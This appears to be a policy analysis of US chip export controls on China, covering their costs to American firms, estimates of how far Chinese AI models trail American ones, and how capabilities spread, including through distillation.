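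By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat idle in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). In the blog post *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*, Mark (2026) traces the 600,000 figure to a Reuters report of 5 November. That many chips would equal about a third of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

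The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. At $25,000 each, that many chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from the whole H200 generation in the three months to 25 October, enough for about 100,000 chips at that price. The 600,000 may include chips that Nvidia sold in earlier months or hadn't yet counted as sold.

American licensing doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to Nvidia's H200 sales to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

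One explanation for Beijing's behaviour is that China is set on self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. The plans of 2006 and 2015 support this, and Rasser told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic", given its history and industrial policy. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown said of the H200 that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

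The other explanation is that earlier bans taught China not to rely on American suppliers. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. CSIS describes this as a turning point for Chinese leaders, who used it to justify a much harder push for self-reliance. A year later YMTC, a memory-chip maker, had more than 800 people, including its suppliers' staff, working full-time to remove American technology from its production. YMTC did this because it feared American controls, though no significant one applied to it at the time.

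Both explanations seem partly true. The first fits the government, which wanted Chinese chips long before 2018. The second fits some of the companies, many of which preferred foreign chips because they were better, until the ZTE ban changed what some of them did. Companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, though, and asked for more than 400,000 H200s in 2026. Officials were holding them back, which fits the first explanation better.

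IFP suggested another possibility in 2025, that Beijing was refusing weaker chips to negotiate for better ones. Beijing's conduct so far can't rule this out, since Washington has never offered it a Blackwell chip.

Which explanation is right matters less for deciding whether to keep the existing controls than for deciding whether to add new ones. If the bans of 2018 to 2022 made China more determined to build its own chip industry, lifting the controls now wouldn't undo that, because Chinese officials know that a later president could bring them back. But a new ban on something China still buys freely, such as older chipmaking tools, could have the same effect that the ZTE ban had.

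Selling under these conditions could even make China less dependent on American chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing allowed the H200s in order to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If so, China is buying American chips for training, where it is shortest of compute, and can stop when Huawei's improve.

Huang can reasonably reply that Chinese companies still strongly want Nvidia's products, as their demand for the H200 shows, and that Beijing may find it hard to resist that demand for years. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Chinese labs do depend on Nvidia, but smuggled and rented chips have sustained that dependence without legal sales. The November 2026 rule on overseas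 data centres will test it. If Chinese labs lose their rented Nvidia chips and move their training to Huawei's, Huang will have been right that American policy can push them off Nvidia's software.

### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's annual reports show that its sales to China grew under the controls, but much more slowly than its sales elsewhere. Revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, or 26 per cent of the total, to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent. If China's share had stayed at 26 per cent and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia's revenue in the later year would have been about $23 billion higher. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

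Nvidia's licensed sales to China have now ended too, and Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, didn't explain why, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The rule on overseas data centres could cost the company much more. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. Kress answered that its backlog of orders for newer chips would protect overall revenue.

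If Kress is right, chips that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers, and the true cost of the controls is far below $23 billion a year. That holds only when factories are at full capacity, which is also when sales to China would leave American buyers short. It is therefore hard to argue both that the controls cost Nvidia a lot of money and that American customers can't get enough of its chips.

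There is no sign so far that lost sales have cut research spending. Nvidia's rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, covers the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. It compares companies whose executives had told investors that the controls affected them with the rest, looking at research spending in the two years before and after each set of rules. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, both groups raised research spending by about 30 per cent. After October 2022, the affected companies raised it by 68 per cent and the others by 27 per cent.

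That difference comes from the AI boom rather than the controls. The boom began just after the controls did, and the companies affected by the controls sell to AI data centres. Those companies might have spent even more on research with more revenue from China, but the figures show that any damage was too small to outweigh the boom. Crosignani and colleagues didn't measure research spending, but they found no significant fall in capital spending (on buildings and machines).

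American toolmakers lost almost no sales at first. CSIS found that the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that each still made more than 30 per cent of its sales in China in its 2025 financial year. SemiAnalysis calls the harm to these companies exaggerated. But Chinese fabs bought some of the machines early, ahead of the next ban, so some of the loss may still be to come.

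Larger estimates come from models of what could happen. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), for example, models scenarios ranging from American chipmakers losing 10 per cent of their Chinese revenue to a complete break in which they lose all of it to foreign rivals. These scenarios help in judging how bad a full separation would be, but the starting losses are assumptions.

### The satellite rules of 1999

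The usual historical warning about export controls is the case of American satellites. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, the companies' engineers gave China advice that officials in Washington thought could improve missiles. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites on the munitions list from March 1999, so a sale to any country, including an ally, needed the State Department's approval.

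Foreign customers began to look elsewhere. The French company Alcatel Space designed a satellite without the restricted American parts, and some buyers launched it on Chinese rockets. The rule accounts for only part of the fall in the American share of the commercial satellite market that industry groups often cite, from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. That period starts four years before the rule, and the telecoms crash of the early 2000s also cut orders. Congress still changed its mind, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, while keeping the ban on sending them to China.

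China's space industry kept growing throughout, and in 2018 China launched more rockets into orbit than any other country. As with chips, nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

One important weakness in the comparison with AI chips is that a satellite buyer who left an American supplier could get something nearly as good from Europe, while a company that gives up Nvidia gets a much worse chip. The foreign direct product rule also stops TSMC from making a better one for Huawei. The comparison is closer for chipmaking equipment. For several years, until the Netherlands tightened its own rules, ASML could sell China many machines of a kind that American companies couldn't. Crosignani and colleagues use ASML as their example of a foreign supplier that gained.

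The satellite rules did most of their damage among lawful buyers in friendly countries, and the November 2026 licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries now affects some buyers like these. Customers there have some reason to look for another supplier, as satellite buyers did in 1999. For now, Huawei can't take many of their orders because it can't make enough chips for its customers in China.

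## How far behind are Chinese AI models?

The capability claim depends partly on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months between an American model first reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months. Several cover the same models, so much of the difference comes from how people measure the lag.

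### Turning test scores into months

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model may solve 74 per cent of the tasks on one benchmark and 44 per cent on another, and neither score can be converted directly into a number of months behind the leading models.

Analysts therefore start by combining the results into one ability score per model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, does this with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

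Chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 extra points multiplying the odds of solving a task by ten.

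The second step is to look up when the American frontier passed the same score:

Lag = release date of the Chinese model − date an American model first scored as high

American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one exactly. Analysts either use the nearest American models above and below it, which gives a range for the lag, or fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines.

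This lag is backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long China will take to reach today's best American score. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady pace.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro in April and published the results in May. V4 Pro scored 800 points, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

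The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026.

| Test | Subject | Can developers see the tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
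| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly no | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on the mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6 on all of them. On the two tests that CAISI counts as held out, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points. A natural explanation is that DeepSeek trained it on tasks like the public ones, so it does better on those than on unfamiliar ones.

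That is probably part of the explanation, but the table doesn't prove it. All three models score above 90 per cent in mathematics, so those tests leave little room for a gap. The hacking test is public too, and V4 Pro did worst on it. The best comparison is between the two software tests, where V4 Pro trailed by 7 points on the public one and 34 on the private one. But the tasks differ, since SWE-Bench requires fixing an existing program and PortBench requires rewriting a whole tool in another programming language.

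On tests it selected, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The estimated gap is therefore about two months on DeepSeek's choice of tests and eight on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had any results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

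CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues the export controls, so someone in Beijing might distrust it. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results, but it still chose which subjects to include. Hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the score, and V4 Pro did badly in both. A tester who weighted subjects by what customers pay for would probably find a shorter lag.

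That choice affects the estimated gap far more than statistical error does. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress.

### Other Chinese models on CAISI's tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July, a month after Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the model. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months earlier. Z.ai had said that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two much newer Anthropic models. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent to Opus 4.8's 61 per cent, and did no better than V4 Pro.

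The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. On the tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other, except on hacking, where GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead. The July results also include no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

An earlier evaluation shows a similar split between mathematics and longer practical tasks. In late 2025, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. The model scored 93 per cent on one mathematics contest, against 92 for GPT-5, but 40 on a set of hacking problems, against 74 for GPT-5.

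### Epoch AI's longer record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory. By that measure, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a shorter average lag for open-weight models, four months since January. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the same figure to a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

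Epoch AI's estimate of four months is hard to reconcile with the rest of its data. It put the average gap in score at 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since it estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year. Comparing individual models also suggests a longer lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI may treat two models as level when their scores are within the margin of error, which is wide. Its range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or about nine months of progress. Some of the error is probably common to all models and cancels out in a comparison, but any estimate of one model's lag on this index is still rough. Five to seven months looks like a safer estimate for early 2026 than four.

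### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the American advantage was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap once thought to be six to eight months was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The South China Morning Post's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported the same view.

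Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business users. It also came first in a contest run by Arena, where people vote on which model's web pages they prefer. The Decoder reports its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

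The most detailed reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), measured the lag on two indexes using the same method.

| Index | American models just below and above Kimi K3 | Lag from those models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

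Both rows concern the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its tests by hand, and gave 58 per cent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The ECI accounts for each test's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It also covers subjects missing from Moonshot's list, which had no serious mathematics, hacking, biology or chemistry. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

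The ECI figure has weaknesses too. scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2, from the few results available in the first days after its release. On the scores Epoch AI published in May, the bottom of that range matches the American frontier of December 2025 and the top matches the frontier of April 2026, so the lag could have been about three to seven months.

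In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar answer by judgement. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, partly because all its benchmark results came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than the American models did. He added that the lag was shorter than before "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress than it used to.

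Fedasiuk's estimate of a lag of "weeks" was about right for building web pages and some other coding, but the evidence suggested a lag of four to six months in overall ability.

### Percentages and months

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage of the best American score. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

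These small percentages can be consistent with a lag of six or eight months. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference of 5 per cent, though OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The percentage depends on where the scale starts and how much of it the models use. If every model scored 100 points more, their differences in ability would be the same but the percentage gaps would shrink.

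Tests with a maximum score create another problem. As the leading models near 100 per cent, the gap in scores narrows even if the models remain far apart on harder work. Measuring the gap in months avoids both problems, but the result depends on release dates, which labs choose.

### The newest estimates

Later Chinese models did well in some fields. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and KrASIA reported that it ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, behind only Fable 5. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, but only for hacking. GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model on the list of evaluations kept by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so the government's last published estimate of the overall lag is still the six months it gave in July.

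The most recent comparison points to a wider gap. On 8 December 2026, the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. That gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January.

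Part of that change comes from the index itself. Artificial Analysis has released a new version that gives 60 per cent of the weight to tasks outsiders can't see and 55 per cent to complex agent work. January's 4-point gap came from an easier test and isn't comparable. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. If both readings come from the new version, as the article implies, a change of test wouldn't explain that growth.

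At the recent American pace of 7 points in just over a month, an 18-point gap is about three months of progress. That pace was unusually fast, with several new models released in quick succession, so the true lag is probably longer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Given that figure and the summer's ECI and CAISI results, the best estimate for the end of 2026 seems to be a lag of five to nine months in overall ability.

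The episode also shows that extrapolating trends can be unreliable. In July, scaling01 extended the two countries' trends on the old Artificial Analysis index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, though the same method applied to the ECI projected no overtaking. Five months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten.

Chinese models have also lost some of their price advantage. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, against $2.75 for Fable 5. In December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. Comparisons that rank models only by their best score leave out these costs, but the amount of computing each task takes is especially important to a country short of chips.

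### Models that the public can't use

All these estimates date a model by its release, and American labs have recently held some models back. Anthropic gave its staff Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and released it to a limited group of users on 7 April. Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI, reached the public on 9 June. An estimate based on public release therefore dates this level of capability two months later than one based on limited release, and three and a half months later than one based on use inside Anthropic.

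Counting Mythos Preview does not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because American models already on sale before Mythos Preview score higher than Kimi K3. It does change the forward-looking lag a good deal. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would score 161. On the national trend, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. On the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone, they would reach it in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months.

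China was faster in cyber capabilities than in overall ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete software attacks on its own. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models aren't necessarily equal, but a forward-looking estimate of the lag in overall ability can clearly overstate the wait for a particular skill.

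Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models as well. Scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lead. Public release is the right date for measuring the lead in arguments about market share, because a company in Brazil choosing a model can only buy what is on sale. For arguments about AI speeding up AI research, the right date is when a lab's own researchers start using the model.

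### A measurement to agree on in advance

Supporters and opponents of the controls could agree on most of these choices before seeing any results. CAISI has shown how to commit to a list of tests in advance, and the two sides could give most of the weight to tasks that no developer has seen. They would have to exclude tests on which the leading models already score above 90 per cent, because those tests can't distinguish between them. They would also give each model the same budget per task.

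A tester outside the US and China would be easier for both sides to trust. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already compares Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones on hacking tasks. The newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI agree that GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6 in hacking, so two institutes can reach the same answer when they measure the same thing.

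Secret test tasks are harder to protect with closed models, because these run on the developer's servers and the developer could record the tasks. A tester can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Alibaba's best models are closed, as are almost all the leading American ones. A tester of these models would need either a promise that the developer keeps no logs or new tasks for each test.

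The tester should average the lag over a year, because a single release can move it by months, as Kimi K3 did, and the scores are uncertain by several months. The tester could publish two versions, one dated by public release and the other by first use inside the lab, if American labs agreed to disclose that date.

Both sides would then have to state their predictions in advance. The shortest lag in Epoch AI's record is four months and the average is seven, so these are natural markers. People who think the controls hold China back, and that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will hold it back further, should expect an average lag of at least seven months over 2027 and 2028, while people who think chips hardly matter should expect four months or less. A result in between would favour neither side, and is quite likely on the evidence so far.

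## How quickly do AI capabilities spread, and do chips slow them?

Chinese models trail American ones by about five to nine months, even though American companies have about six times as much compute. Whether limiting China's access to chips slows its AI progress depends largely on why that gap is so short. Some people think any new capability spreads within months, so a lead in chips gives little advantage. Others think each new level of capability takes more compute than the last, and that running the experiments behind it and serving its users take even more. On this view, Chinese developers have stayed close by renting Nvidia chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models, and the US government can act against both.

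### How a capability gets from one laboratory to another

| Route | What the follower gets | Can a chip control affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A technique, and the knowledge that it works | Barely, though testing it at scale takes compute |
| Open-weight models | A finished model to run or build on | Only by limiting how many people can use it |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, as training data | Partly, since the follower still has to train its own model |
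| Hiring and theft | Know-how, data or a model's weights | No, though stolen weights need chips to run on |
| Falling training costs | The same ability for less compute | Yes, because the follower's compute decides how long it waits |
| Independent discovery | Nothing from the leader | Yes, because experiments take many chips |

Helen Toner, who heads CSET at Georgetown and once sat on OpenAI's board, described illicit ways that AI capabilities spread in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. According to Toner (2026), the most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, a file of probably several terabytes, because the thief can then skip both the research and the training run. Findings about how to train a model spread more easily, because a useful one may fit in one sentence and researchers take such findings with them when they change jobs.

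Toner gave examples of several kinds of theft, none of which chip controls would have prevented. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its methods. In January 2026 a court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers seized four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American labs.

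AI capabilities spread mostly by lawful means, both into and out of China. Chinese labs publish many of their methods along with their models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that scientists around the world already knew some of DeepSeek's methods before its R1 model shocked investors in early 2025.

### How long should a follower have to wait?

Training costs fall because researchers find better methods, so a developer with few chips can wait until a capability becomes cheap enough to reproduce. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. Then:

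Wait in years = log R ÷ log g

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the follower can match the leader's current capability in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3).

The factor of three is close to a well-known estimate. In a 2024 paper on language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch AI's researchers found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which gives a wait of 17 months to almost four years with R at 10. The tests measured only how well a model predicts text, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be quite different.

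Even the fast end is much longer than the measured lag. Part of the discrepancy comes from the example itself, which assumes that the follower's compute stands still while it waits. In reality the follower buys more chips, and if its compute grows by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes:

Wait in years = log R ÷ log (g × h)

Epoch AI estimates that newly sold chips grow about 2.5-fold a year. If both sides grow at that rate, the tenfold gap delays the follower by about 14 months instead of 25, and a sixfold gap delays it by about 11.

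That still leaves several months to explain. For the lag to be seven months, the follower must be saving about two-thirds of the compute in the tenfold case, or nearly half in the sixfold case. The saving could come from copying, more efficient methods, or the follower putting a larger share of its chips into its main model. Public tests may also overstate Chinese models' abilities, in which case the true lag is longer and there is less to explain.

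### What the training runs used

Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside its capability scores. The units here are septillions (10²⁴) of calculations.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
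| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, three months explains a factor of only about 1.3, which leaves a factor of six unexplained. Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute, and the same calculation leaves a factor of nearly seven unexplained.

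Much of that saving seems to be available to anyone trying to reach a known level of capability with less compute, so copying and Chinese ingenuity probably don't explain all of it. OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, came within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet five months later, with a seventh of the compute. That leaves a factor of about four unexplained, even though OpenAI isn't short of chips and had no need to copy a rival. Part of the saving may come from training the small model on answers from OpenAI's own larger ones, which is lawful distillation. Toner notes that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

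Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and every score has a margin of error of several points. The compute column also leaves out the compute used for experiments, failed runs and any training data generated by another company's model. Compute alone does not determine a model's score, since xAI used nearly eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 and got a lower score.

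The Chinese runs are also small in absolute terms. If a developer gets about a third of an H100's rated speed in training, training DeepSeek-V3.2 would have taken roughly 2,500 H100s for two months, and GPT-5 nearly 40,000. No plausible chip control could have prevented a run as small as V3.2's, and a run the size of GPT-5's would have taken only about 2 per cent of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

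Supporters of the controls can answer that the final training run uses only a small part of the compute a developer needs. Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made this point at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He thought American compute might be ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and said that OpenAI put much of its compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. If he is right, the shortage limits how many ideas a Chinese lab can try, and data on training runs would not show this effect.

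### The accusations about distillation

Distillation got its name from a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who used a large model to train a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Distillation supplies only training data, so the developer still needs a model and chips to train it on.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, premium subscriptions that whole teams shared, and software that switched to another pathway when an American company blocked one.

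The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and conclude that it greatly shortens development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. That objection is fair but limited, and it also applies to the table above.

The advisory's evidence is better on whether distillation happened than on how much it mattered. Some details are also hard to accept as written. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight came out after R1's release in January 2025, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September, after the stated period. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

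Their account of Kimi K3 has a similar problem with dates. They say Moonshot trained K3 on significant data taken from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 was released to the public only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters around that data in that time, but it could have used the data in the last stage of training, when developers teach a nearly finished model to write code and carry out tasks. This would fit K3's results, which were close to Fable 5's in coding and web design but far behind the best American models in mathematics.

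*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be about 46 billion tokens, perhaps 1 per cent of the several trillion words used to train a leading model. Even that share can matter a great deal if it consists of worked solutions to hard problems.

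*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, the university and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach appeals to companies short of compute because an American model answers a hard question once and the team can reuse the answer many times.

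These documents show that the practice is common, but not that it accounts for the best Chinese models, because most of the cases involve small models and fairly old teacher models.

People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks the evidence of distillation is strong but that it is unlikely to be the primary factor. Her view seems the best supported, given how much of the saving OpenAI achieved without a rival's help. The official's claim would be easier to assess if the government published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without the distilled data.

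The Chinese government has denied wrongdoing more than it has denied that distillation takes place. Associated Press (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice worldwide and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the agency's questions. A US official said that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

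An analysis from China's Fudan University describes the distillation accusations as mainly political and predicts that they will lead to export controls aimed more directly at models and algorithms. That is a reasonable prediction about US policy, but it is not evidence of whether distillation works.

American companies have tightened their defences. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. But Toner warns that the measures that catch distillers also flag honest customers. The advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make such mistakes worse, because a wrongly suspected customer would get bad answers without knowing it.

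### What Chinese companies say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese executives have made many similar remarks, and since the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres they have also begun to announce consequences.

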